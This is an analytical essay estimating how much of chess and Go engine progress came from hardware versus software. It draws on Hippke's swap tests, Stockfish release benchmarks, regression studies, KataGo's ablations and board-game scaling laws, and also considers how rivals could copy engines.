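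An early experiment by the same team is more revealing about copying. They trained transformers on games by two versions of Leela, one using a convolutional network, the older type, and the other using a transformer. The resulting transformers were almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues concluded that the teacher's strength mattered far more than its network design. They give no figures for this comparison, but the result fits what happened with Stockfish, which learned from a teacher whose network is nothing like its own.

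### The limits of imitating a search

A student engine trained to imitate a searching teacher learns to play moves that only make sense with search. The teacher can play a risky sacrifice because it will calculate the follow-up move by move, but a student without search may copy the sacrifice and then play the next moves badly. The student's errors also lead to positions that were rare in the teacher's games, so it has had little training on them.

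In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to correct this by further training the network that Leela's project had released, using self-play without search. After 2,000 training steps, the best version was about 17 Elo stronger, with a margin of error of 8. Because this was the best of many versions, the true gain is probably smaller.

They also trained a version on puzzle solutions alone. It solved 96.8 per cent of the test puzzles, up from 93.9, but was 258 Elo weaker in play. Puzzles nearly always contain a winning tactic, unlike most positions in a game. A copier who collects only a teacher's most striking answers could also end up with a network that does well on tests but plays badly.

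Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling any of these networks grandmasters. Claims of grandmaster strength rest on ratings from fast online games or engine tournaments, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of serious human chess.

### What copying through outputs costs

Leela's training files contain billions of conclusions in a format that Stockfish's trainer can read, although Yudkowsky thought a developer couldn't get such conclusions from another program. His argument that the second program would have to learn again holds up better, since Stockfish's developers still had to train their own network on those files.

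Training on another engine's games and evaluations can take little compute once the labels exist. Stockfish's trainer needed a couple of hours, though DeepMind used 128 of its AI chips for each of its large transformers. Making the labels usually takes more compute. cp4space points out that it takes orders of magnitude more than training an NNUE network on them, because each label requires its own search.

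Once labels are published, the next copier doesn't have to generate them. DeepMind released its 15.3 billion labels, which take up 1.2 terabytes. Monroe and colleagues reused Leela's games, which let them skip what they call by far the most expensive part of AlphaZero's method. The remaining obstacles can be mundane. In the forum thread *Just a curious question*, one engine programmer could download Leela's latest data but couldn't convert it for his own trainer, apparently because the file format had changed.

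If nobody has published suitable labels, the copier must be able to run the teacher. This is easy with Stockfish, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) and *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) both used to label positions for new networks. An owner can make it much harder by keeping the engine on a private server. At 100 queries a second, a copier would need almost five years to collect as many labels as DeepMind used. DeepMind did not let outsiders query AlphaZero.

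## Old engines on new hardware, and the record of ratings

Stockfish's developers play each new version against the previous one on the same computers, so any gain must come from the software. Over the history of computer chess, however, programs and computers improved together. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) reports that the leader on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's (SSDF) rating list in 1984 had 1,631 points and ran on a 4 MHz processor. By 2020 the leading engine, Stockfish 12, ran at 3.6 GHz. Anyone could download Stockfish for free, but users still had to buy a fast computer. The share of the improvement that came from software therefore affects how much of it a rival could have copied.

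### The two swap tests

When a new engine replaces an old one, the compute multiplier at a given playing strength is

compute the old engine needs / compute the new engine needs

If the old engine has to search 8 million positions a move to play as well as the new one does with 1 million, the multiplier is 8.

In July 2021 Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for measuring the multiplier in two ways:

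- **New engine on old hardware.** The old engine plays on a computer from its own time. The tester slows the new engine down until the two are equal.
- **Old engine on new hardware.** The new engine plays on a modern computer. The tester gives the old engine more and more compute until it catches up.

Christiano expected the answers to differ. He imagined, for example, a new engine that could win with 1 per cent of the old computer's power, a multiplier of 100, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new computer's power.

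One reason is diminishing returns. Suppose new software adds 100 Elo at any speed. On a slow computer, where doubling the speed also adds 100 Elo, the old engine can catch up with twice the compute. On a fast computer, where a doubling adds only 25 Elo, it needs four doublings, or 16 times the compute. More generally, if each doubling adds g points, the old engine needs 2^(D/g) times the compute to make up a lead of D points.

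The other reason is that programmers write for the computers they have. Suppose each extra level of search triples an old engine's work but only doubles a new engine's, because the new one prunes better. Searching four levels then takes the old engine 81 units of work and the new one 16, a factor of about five. At ten levels the figures are 59,049 and 1,024, a factor of about 58. A programmer with a slow computer would have had little reason to look for such an improvement.

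Real engines show the same pattern. Figures in *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, imply that Stockfish 10 searches about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30 and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. The newer engine skips more moves, so its search to a given depth may be less reliable, and these ratios therefore aren't compute multipliers.

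### Stockfish 8 at lower speeds

Hippke had already tried the first test with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 with a hand-written evaluation function. Hippke simulated older computers by giving the engine less time. One copy played with 90 seconds for 40 moves and another with 45, and Hippke kept halving the time from there. The test started from a rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions a move.

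The first halving cost 14 Elo and the twelfth cost 335. Adding up the losses in groups of four gives:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Loss over four halvings | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 899 | 225 |

The steps are uneven, with one halving in the middle lowering the rating by 53 Elo and the next by 175. Hippke played only 100 games for some steps, which leaves a standard error of about 22 Elo at typical draw rates, but played 1,000 for the slower half. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still far too large to be chance.

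Hippke then matched these search speeds to computers costing less than $1,000. A 1995 Pentium ran Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions a second, and a 2021 AMD processor ran it at 71 million. By this estimate, an ordinary PC with Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. Actual PC programs reached that level in about 2006, so the hardware was ready roughly ten years before the software. An earlier version, *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), had estimated 1994 instead of 1997, on a 100 MHz 486.

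By interpolation from Hippke's data, Stockfish 8 needed to search only about 80,000 positions a move to reach a rating of 2,850, roughly Kasparov's. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, using 480 specially made chips. IBM's hardware would have been hard for a rival to copy, but a rival with software from twenty years later would not have needed it.

The date is approximate. Hippke thought that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few. The experiment also kept memory constant, although old computers had much less of it. In the Stockfish project's tests, cutting the table in which the engine stores its search results from 64 megabytes to 16 made no measurable difference, but cutting it to 1 megabyte lowered the engine's rating by 48 Elo. On the other hand, Hippke ran Stockfish 8 unchanged, and a programmer could probably have made it faster on an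 old processor. The 3,302 rating comes from games between computers, so 2,850 on that scale may not mean the same as 2,850 among human players.

Hippke's losses at the fast end also look too small. The Stockfish project found that giving an engine eight times as long, starting from one minute per player, added 218 Elo. In Hippke's table, an eightfold cut from the top speed lowers the rating by only 62 Elo, although the two tests cover roughly the same search speeds. The engine versions probably differed, and the project started its games from varied openings, while Hippke's games used no opening book and may have produced more draws. Returns also diminish in the project's data. Searching eight levels instead of seven adds 191 Elo, but 18 instead of 17 adds 52.

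Neural networks did worse on slow computers. In the 2020 experiment, Leela reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to reach the same rating. Some networks would not have fitted into an old computer's memory, so a rival who obtained their weights in the 1990s could not have run them.

### Stockfish 3 with 32 times the compute

The second swap test is harder because an old engine may lose every game, which shows that the gap is large but not how large. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, from a line of programs that were among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, against a 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

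*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor ran Stockfish at 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, about eight times as many. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo. To match Stockfish 13, it needed 32 times the compute, with a range of 30 to 35.

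Hippke compared the 189 points with two estimates of the gap between the engines. The gap was 379 points in the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), whose testers play engines by many programmers against one another. It was larger, at 631 points, in the Stockfish project's tests of its own versions, because games between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences. Hippke concluded that compute accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and algorithms for 50 to 70 per cent.

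This calculation has a flaw. CCRL adjusts its thinking times to a single reference processor, as Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*, explains. The 379 points therefore already compare the engines at equal speed, and all of them come from software. The gain from faster hardware is an addition to the 379 points, not a part of them. The table gives Hippke's two shares and two that count hardware separately:

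| Calculation | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippke, with the CCRL gap | 189 of 379 Elo | The other 190 | 50% |
| Hippke, with the self-test gap | 189 of 631 Elo | The other 442 | 70% |
| Both gains added, with the CCRL gap | 189 Elo | 379 Elo | 67% |
| Doublings of compute | 3 (8 times) | 5 (32 times) | 62.5% |

The last line is the simplest, because it needs no rating list. Over eight years hardware became eight times as fast, which is three doublings, and the software improvement was worth five more doublings. The third line relies on the assumption that Stockfish 13 would gain as much from a faster computer as Stockfish 3 did. If it gained less, software's share would be larger. When the answer depends on which change comes first, researchers sometimes average over both orders, which is called a Shapley decomposition.

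Hippke's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The first three doublings brought 189 Elo, or 63 each, which leaves 190 for the last two, or 95 each. With diminishing returns, the later doublings should have brought less. Mixing ratings from a list with the results of private matches could explain this, as could chance, since Hippke considered 100 games enough for a useful result.

Every game had 30 seconds or less on the clock. Hippke expected the result to hold for longer games but had not tried them. The command printed in the post uses Stockfish 14 as the new engine instead of 13, and gives it twice as much time as Stockfish 3, when the test requires the new engine to have less. The command is probably only an example, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out the real settings.

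The estimate of the hardware gain is also slightly too high. Giving an engine eight times as long to search helps it more than using extra cores to search eight times as many positions a second, because the cores duplicate some of one another's work. In the Stockfish project's tests, eight times as long added 218 Elo, while eight parallel threads added 179.

Software therefore contributed more than hardware to the strength of a home chess computer in these eight years. It was also easier to copy, because Stockfish was open source and anyone could get the 32-fold multiplier by downloading version 13. If the developers had kept the code private, the multiplier would have been just as large, but a rival would have had to reverse-engineer the program or find the same improvements independently.

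### The 1995 championship

Christiano used Hippke's data to make a comparison over a longer period, between Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world championship, and Stockfish 8. He chose Stockfish 8 because it came before the neural networks, so the comparison would leave out most of the compute used in development. He estimated that someone with the later software could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner. Someone with the old software and hardware from 20 years later would have cut the winner's spending by a factor of far more than 1,000.

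A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about 10, so software's share of the progress is at most 36 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent in the test with Stockfish 3 and 13. The two results are compatible because they measure progress at very different levels of play. Christiano pointed out that software would look much more important if the goal were to match the strength of 2015 engines instead of those from 1995. Nobody could have given Fritz enough compute to play at the 2015 level.

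His estimate also gives a rough idea of how far know-how alone could have taken a project in 1995. A rival could have matched a team with a 20-year lead in software by spending 50 times as much on compute, which would have been expensive for most chess programmers, though perhaps not for IBM. At the playing strength of 2015, no realistic budget would have been enough, and the rival would have had to copy the software.

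### Measurements from newer engines

The Stockfish project has since run the second swap test on a larger scale, with tens of thousands of games for each setting. It gave Stockfish 14, from July 2021, more time than Stockfish 17, from September 2024. The table shows the newer engine's lead in Elo:

| Stockfish 14's time | Fast games (10 seconds for Stockfish 17, plus 0.1 per move) | Slower games (60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move) |
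|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

At equal time, the lead is almost the same in both columns, but Stockfish 14 needs a larger multiple of that time to close it in the slower games. In fast games, it catches up when given a little more than six times as long. For the slower games, *Useful data* gives a multiplier of 16. The published results stop at 8, so this figure is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, because going from four to eight times as long closes the gap by about 40 points and leaves Stockfish 14 with 46 to make up.

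The choice of openings affects the Elo lead more than it affects the multiplier. The games in the table began from unbalanced positions, which produce fewer draws. With more balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead in fast games fell from 165 to 108 Elo, but Stockfish 14 still needed four to six times as long to match it.

According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, which uses the smaller figure, people upgrading from version 14 can analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. A sixfold gain in 38 months is a doubling about every 15 months. From version 3 to version 13, the gain was equivalent to a doubling about every 19 months, and the home processors in Hippke's comparison took more than two and a half years to double in speed. However, Stockfish's developers trained the later networks on Leela's evaluations, so the sixfold gain includes better weights as well as better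 algorithms.

Computer Chess Index (2026) provides a longer record on one unchanged processor. It rates fifteen versions of Stockfish, from 8 to 18, at three speeds, with about 8, 60 and 144 seconds per player. Four of them show the trend:

| Version | Released | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | 3,032 | 3,279 | 3,309 |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
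| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

Each column has its own scale, so ratings can be compared only within a column. Since 2016, Stockfish has gained 521 Elo in the fastest games and about 350 in the slower ones. With more time, even the older versions find most of the right moves, and there are more draws.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether the switch to neural evaluation was a noticeable jump, and the table shows a clear one. Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, gained 168, 105 and 90 Elo over its predecessor in under eight months. At the rate of the previous three years, those gains would have taken two to four years. The jump was still much smaller than the one Christiano had calculated for Go, which fits his suggestion that a new idea adds less where programmers have already made many small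 improvements.

Leela's newer network led the older one by more than 100 Elo at all three time limits that Monroe and colleagues tried. Stockfish gained 46 Elo in similar tests from the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17. Monroe and colleagues did not measure how much extra time Leela's older network would have needed to catch up, so there is no time multiplier to compare with Stockfish's.

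### Fifty points a year

Before anyone ran these tests, rating lists were the main evidence about the effect of hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected several of these lists and found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year for four decades. She attributed roughly half of that gain to hardware, but warned that the estimates were very noisy.

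Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Chess programmers commonly assumed that doubling a processor's speed added 60 Elo. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would have contributed 30 of the 50 points a year. But Hippke's data suggest that no single number works at all speeds. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each extra level of search was worth about 200 Elo up to a rating of 2,000, and less beyond that.

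Two chess authors, Levy and Newborn, later tried to confirm the 200-point figure by comparing the rise in ratings between 1978 and 1989 with the extra search depth that faster hardware had allowed. The numbers agreed, but their method attributed the entire rise to hardware. Grace noticed that the numbers could agree only if software had hardly improved in those eleven years, which she thought implausible.

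The most noticeable jump in the SSDF ratings has the same problem. In 2008 the testers moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. A new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time, so the top rating rose for two reasons. Two other lists jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, which suggests that much of the rise came from Rybka. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calculates that the 2008 jump was worth about four years of ordinary progress. It found no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

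Changes in how engines are rated can also look like changes in strength. On one list, all the top engines lost about 200 points in early 2012, though the programs were no weaker. After 2008 the best SSDF rating fell about as often as it rose, which makes little sense when testers can keep using the old champion.

These ratings also help show whether open-source code sped up progress in chess. Yudkowsky wrote that open-source programs undeniably had, but in the same year Grace looked for the acceleration and couldn't find it. She saw decades of steady gains, the jump in 2008 and no acceleration after that. She also quotes Robert Houdart, though, who wrote that his engine Houdini would not have been nearly as strong without IPPOLIT and Stockfish.

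Both observations can be right. Open code can bring a follower up to the leader's level without making the leader improve faster, and a graph of the top rating shows only the leader. Grace's data also ended in 2013, the year Stockfish's developers began testing changes on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's later gains make the flat stretch after 2008 look like a pause, and problems with the rating lists may have contributed to it.

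Grace found that the handicap a Go program needed against the same human opponent fell by about one stone a year. A program won about 65 per cent of its games against a copy with half the compute, a lead of roughly 100 Elo, and the advantage shrank as both were given more compute. She again estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress. But many of the ratings came from an online server where programmers could use any computer they liked, and they tended to use better ones for important tournaments.

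### Regressions on chess and Go programs

Thompson and colleagues replaced such estimates with a statistical analysis. They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990, then fitted a straight line to each game's data. They also checked the results by comparing the change in rating with the change in computing power from one program to the next:

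| Game | Programs | Elo per tenfold compute | R² | Elo per tenfold, using changes | R², using changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 | 0.88 | 93 | 0.03 |
| Go | 104 | 246 | 0.49 | 209 | 0.24 |

A gain of 242 Elo from ten times the compute is about 73 Elo per doubling. When the Deep Blue team planned their hardware, they expected a tenfold increase to add 200 Elo.

R² is the proportion of the variation in ratings that the fitted line accounts for. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess, leaving 12 per cent for other factors, such as algorithms that improved independently of computing power. In Go, computing power explains about half.

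Computing power and algorithms improved over the same decades, so programs with more compute usually had better algorithms too. The fitted line combines both effects, so the high R² doesn't mean that compute caused 88 per cent of the progress. For example, chess programs gained 37.6 Elo a year on average, while their computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 100 Elo by itself, compute would account for 14 points a year and better algorithms for the other 23.6.

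If every year followed this pattern exactly, the ratings would lie on a straight line with a slope of 37.6 / 0.14, or about 269 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. R² would be 1, and computing power would appear to explain the whole gain in ratings, although it would actually have contributed 37 per cent of it.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that two rising trends can produce a false correlation. They defend their causal reading by arguing that engineers have shown by experiment that more compute improves performance, and that nobody would have spent so much on hardware if it didn't. Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, as are the swap tests, but neither argument shows how much of the historical gain came from compute.

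Analysing changes from one program to the next removes most of the shared trend. For chess, this reduces the effect from 242 Elo to 93, with a standard error of 55, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. The Go result holds up much better. This check is strict because it allows programmers no time to adapt to new hardware, so the true effect for chess could well be larger than 93. Still, the 88 per cent figure clearly depends on the trend.

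Another problem in chess is that Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in positions searched per second, which depends on the program as well as the computer. By this measure, a programmer who rewrites an evaluation function so that the engine searches twice as fast has doubled its computing power without changing the hardware. An engine with a slow, accurate evaluation seems to use very little computing power. AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, though its hardware was not a thousand times weaker. For Go, Thompson and colleagues counted arithmetic operations per second, which avoids this problem.

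Stockfish's record on a fixed processor is hard to reconcile with a 12 per cent share for algorithms. Between versions 8 and 18, it gained 38 to 56 Elo a year, depending on the time limit. That is at least as fast as the average gain from all causes in Thompson and colleagues' data. The rating scales differ, and recent progress may be unusual, but software improvements this large can't be a minor source of progress.

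Spending on chess hardware supports the same conclusion. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the computers peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997. Later champions played better on cheaper hardware. Falling chip prices were part of the reason, but after 1997 a rival no longer needed a budget like IBM's to compete at the top.

### Compute used before the game begins

Neither the swap tests nor the regressions count training compute. Hippke measured only how much the engines calculated while playing. Thompson and colleagues likewise recorded the computing power of the system that played the games, so their Go data leave out the compute AlphaGo Zero used for self-play. The regression therefore groups gains from more training compute with gains from better algorithms, under other factors.

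Leaving out training compute makes little difference to most of the chess data, which end in 2019, before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Even before that, though, programmers used a lot of compute to play test games for tuning hand-written rules. The omission matters much more in Go, because AlphaGo Zero used far more hardware in training than in its matches.

A commenter on Christiano's post gave a more extreme case. The Go program KataGo can reach 5 dan on an online server using its trained network with almost no search, on a single processor core. The commenter argued that older programs couldn't reach this level even on large clusters, in which case no finite multiplier describes the gap. They attributed most of the gain to hardware rather than algorithms, because the search methods were fairly old and only new chips had made large networks practical to train. A regression that counted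 only playing compute would attribute the program's strength to software instead.

Christiano foresaw part of this problem and asked testers to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics if producing them had taken more compute than the old engine's makers could have obtained. Endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces, matter little. According to *Useful data*, tables for up to six pieces added about 16 Elo to versions of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation, but less than 3 to Stockfish 15 and nothing measurable to Stockfish 17.1.

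The weights are harder to leave out, because Stockfish 13 without its network would need a different evaluation function and would no longer be the engine that Hippke tested. Its 32-fold multiplier therefore includes the benefit of training compute that Stockfish 3 never had. A rival without access to the weights would have to repeat the training.

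## Board-game experiments that change the learning method

Old engines differ from new ones in many ways at once, so matches between them can't show which change made the difference. In a training experiment, researchers isolate one change by training two networks that differ only in that respect and playing them against each other. Apart from luck, any gap in strength comes from that change. Most of these experiments use programs modelled on AlphaZero, because the same training loop works for everything from Connect Four to full-size Go.

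### AlphaGo Zero's data and network design

Silver and colleagues ran two such experiments on AlphaGo Zero. In one, they kept the network design the same and changed the training data. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the one trained on self-play overtook it within a day.

DeepMind's internal tournament gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online, had the same algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-made input features. Its rating was 4,858, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, and it lost their match 89–11. Because the two programs also differed in their inputs, the 327-point gap doesn't isolate the harm done by human data.

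The other experiment kept the data the same and changed the network. AlphaGo used one network for move probabilities and another for the value of a position, both built from plain convolutional layers, which combine each point on the board with its neighbours. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, built from residual blocks, which make deep networks easier to train by adding a correction to their input instead of replacing it. The team trained all four combinations of these designs on the same self-play games, then tested each with AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds a move. Residual blocks added 600 Elo or more, and combining the two networks added about another 600.

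The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better. It also needed less computation, so the search could examine more positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that a network trained for both tasks has to learn features useful for both.

The two changes together added about 1,200 Elo, close to the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. But all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played. In a full self-play run, the old design would have learned from its own weaker games, and the gap between the designs might have been wider.

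These gains were large, but a rival could copy both changes from the paper. The trained weights were harder to obtain, and they were valuable even without search. On their own they were rated 3,055, only 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion using a full search on 176 GPUs.

### How KataGo's techniques work

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, built the Go program KataGo to find out how much computation better methods could save in self-play. Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random weights and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes a main training run of 19 days and two-day ablation runs, each leaving out one of KataGo's techniques.

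**Playout cap randomization.** A game has only one result, however many positions it contains, so the network learns to judge positions fastest from many quick games. But it needs deep searches to improve its move probabilities, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's initial probabilities. AlphaZero compromised by using 800 simulations for every move. KataGo searches a random quarter of its moves deeply, with 600 simulations early in training, and the rest with 100. It stores only the deeply searched positions as training data. The average is 225 simulations a move, so for the same compute KataGo plays 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 simulations throughout, and still gets two-thirds as many deeply searched positions.

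**Forced playouts and policy target pruning.** Wu noticed that when AlphaZero's added noise turned up a good move, the move could look bad on its first simulation and never get another. KataGo guarantees every move it has tried at least

√(2 × P × N)

simulations, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of simulations so far. With P = 0.02 and N = 600, that is about five. Most of these moves really are bad, and the network would learn to waste probability on them. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced simulations from the training target, unless the search came to like the move for its own sake.

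**Global pooling.** A convolutional network needs many layers to carry information across a Go board. KataGo's pooling layers calculate a feature's average and maximum over the whole board and feed them back to every point. This helps with ko, a repeating capture in which a player must make a threat elsewhere before recapturing.

**Extra predictions.** During training, KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's reply, the final score and who will own each point at the end. If a player loses because a group of stones in one corner dies, the result alone doesn't show the learning algorithm where the network went wrong, but the ownership target marks that corner.

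**Go-specific inputs.** KataGo's code calculates some facts about the position and passes them to the network, such as how many empty points adjoin a group and whether a ladder would capture it. ELF OpenGo never fully learned to judge ladders. KataGo also has two small shortcuts for finishing games that are already decided.

The table shows what each technique was worth after about two days of training:

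| Technique removed | Elo lost | Training time needed to reach the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |

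The compute multipliers in the last column have a product of 9.1, but multiplying them assumes that each technique helps by the same factor whether or not the others are present. The table covers only seven of the 64 possible combinations of the six techniques, including the complete program. The product will be too low if two techniques correct the same weakness, because removing either one does little harm while the other still works. If one technique works only when another is present, removing either loses the whole benefit, so the product includes that benefit twice.

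The multipliers also apply only to one stage of training. Global pooling, forced playouts and predicting the opponent's reply helped little at first but more as the runs went on, so Wu suspected that 9.1 was an underestimate for the full 19 days.

### What the fifty-fold saving measures

Wu reports that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods, based on a comparison with ELF OpenGo. KataGo used about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu counted 74 GPU-years for ELF, excluding training after the network its team chose as final. KataGo also finished slightly stronger, winning three 400-game matches by 69 to 96 Elo.

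GPU-years depend on how well each team wrote its code, so Wu also compared the number of network evaluations, weighted by the size of the network. The computation needed to run a network with b residual blocks and c channels (features calculated at each point) is roughly proportional to b × c². By this measure the reduction was again about fifty-fold. Against Leela Zero it was about tenfold, although Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep and bugs had slowed its early training.

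The ablations explain a factor of 9, leaving a factor of 5.5 unexplained. Some of that probably comes from starting with a small network. KataGo's first network had 6 blocks of 96 channels and took a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as its last, which had 20 blocks of 256. By a rough calculation from Wu's figures, generating all the training positions with the last network would have taken about 1.6 times as much computation. ELF also ran 1,600 simulations for every move, while Wu's ablations with a fixed number used at most 600, so they don't measure any computation ELF wasted by searching more than it needed to. Wu also attributes part of the difference to infrastructure and implementation, but couldn't rebuild a system with thousands of chips to check.

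Most of the saving doesn't depend on Go. Without the Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, it would fall from 50-fold to about 32-fold, if the two-day multiplier held for the whole run. The ownership and score targets are also specific to Go, though Wu thought predicting the parts of a result would help in other games. Without those targets as well, the saving would be about 20-fold.

The techniques are easy to copy. Wu published KataGo's code, data and trained networks. The settings for the extra predictions were mostly guesses, because Wu lacked the resources to tune them, so a rival doesn't have to find exact values. Several people used the code to train networks to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. In Wu's run, KataGo reached strong professional level in under two days and superhuman level in about a week.

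This also makes a leader's weights less of a barrier to rivals. When Facebook trained ELF, a rival without its weights needed 2,000 GPUs to produce equally strong ones in two weeks. After Wu's paper, a rival could do it in under three weeks with fewer than 30 GPUs.

### KataGo since 2019

KataGo's developers trained it again from December 2019 to June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, the new run's methods were 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as those of 2019. With the same number of GPUs, the new run passed the old one's final strength in 12 to 14 days. It then continued with up to 47 GPUs, for a total of 157 days.

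| Network | Days of self-play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 run, 20 blocks | 19 | 908 |
| 2020 run, 20 blocks | 15.5 | 959 |
| 2020 run, 20 blocks, final | 157 | 1,645 |
| 2020 run, 40 blocks, final | 157 | 1,919 |

These ratings come from games with the same number of simulations for each side, which favours large, slow networks. The 40-block network leads the 20-block one by 274 points but takes about twice as long to run. According to KataGo's public training site, doubling the speed is worth very roughly 150 to 250 Elo, so most of that lead might disappear if both networks had the same time.

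Lowering the learning rate made a surprisingly large difference at the end. The 40-block network gained only 3 Elo between day 117 and day 145, while the developers experimented with outside data, but it gained 229 Elo in under two weeks after they lowered the rate. An ablation that stopped on day 145 would have missed this gain, and it could have ranked two methods wrongly if only one had already had its learning rate cut.

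Better search can make a program stronger without changing its weights. In the forum post *KataGo v1.7.0 is released*, Wu reported a change to the search that seemed to add 20 to 60 Elo to many different networks. Anyone who already had a KataGo network could get the gain by updating the program.

Volunteers have generated KataGo's self-play games since November 2020, and had produced more than 106 million by autumn 2026. In March 2026 a contributor called hzy released a strong new network that had learned mostly from this public data, using a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments). Because the data already existed, hzy could try a new learning algorithm without first running years of self-play. KataGo's self-play began switching to transformers in August. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier networks,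 and suspect that training problems still limit their performance.

### Compute and strength on Hex

Wu compared different learning methods at equal compute, whereas Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* kept the method fixed and varied the compute. Jones chose Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules.

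Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single unit, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 units each. He saved 2,800 versions during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of this size, and its rating was set to zero on the scale. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours, little enough for one person to rent.

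For each board size, Jones plotted the best strength any network reached with a given amount of training compute. The curves all start flat, while the networks play no better than at random, then climb steadily and level off at perfect play. On the climb, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved with each board size he added.

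The figure of 500 depends somewhat on the choice of opponents. Jones got about 600 when he rated every network only by its games against one top player, but the pattern was otherwise the same. He ran this check because Elo ratings can mislead if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Jones varied the search size of networks trained on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512 and found that a tenfold increase in training compute allowed a fifteenfold cut in playing compute at the same level of play. For example, a network with ten times the training compute could match another by searching 20 positions instead of 300. No further cut is possible once the search is down to one position.

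A rival with a tenth of the leader's training budget could play as well by searching 15 times as much at every move, provided more search still improved the weaker network's play. The extra search is practical for a single match but requires a lot of computation for an engine that plays millions of games.

### Were AlphaGo Zero's networks too small?

Neumann and Gros did a similar study of Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, they trained each network size six times from different random weights to average out luck. They express their results as a power law. If player i has compute C_i and player j has C_j, and each uses the best network size for its budget, player i's expected score is

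E = 1 / (1 + (C_j / C_i)^α)

and ten times the compute adds 400 × α Elo.

| Game | α | Elo for ten times the training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Hex, from Jones's data | About 1.3 | About 520 | 71% |

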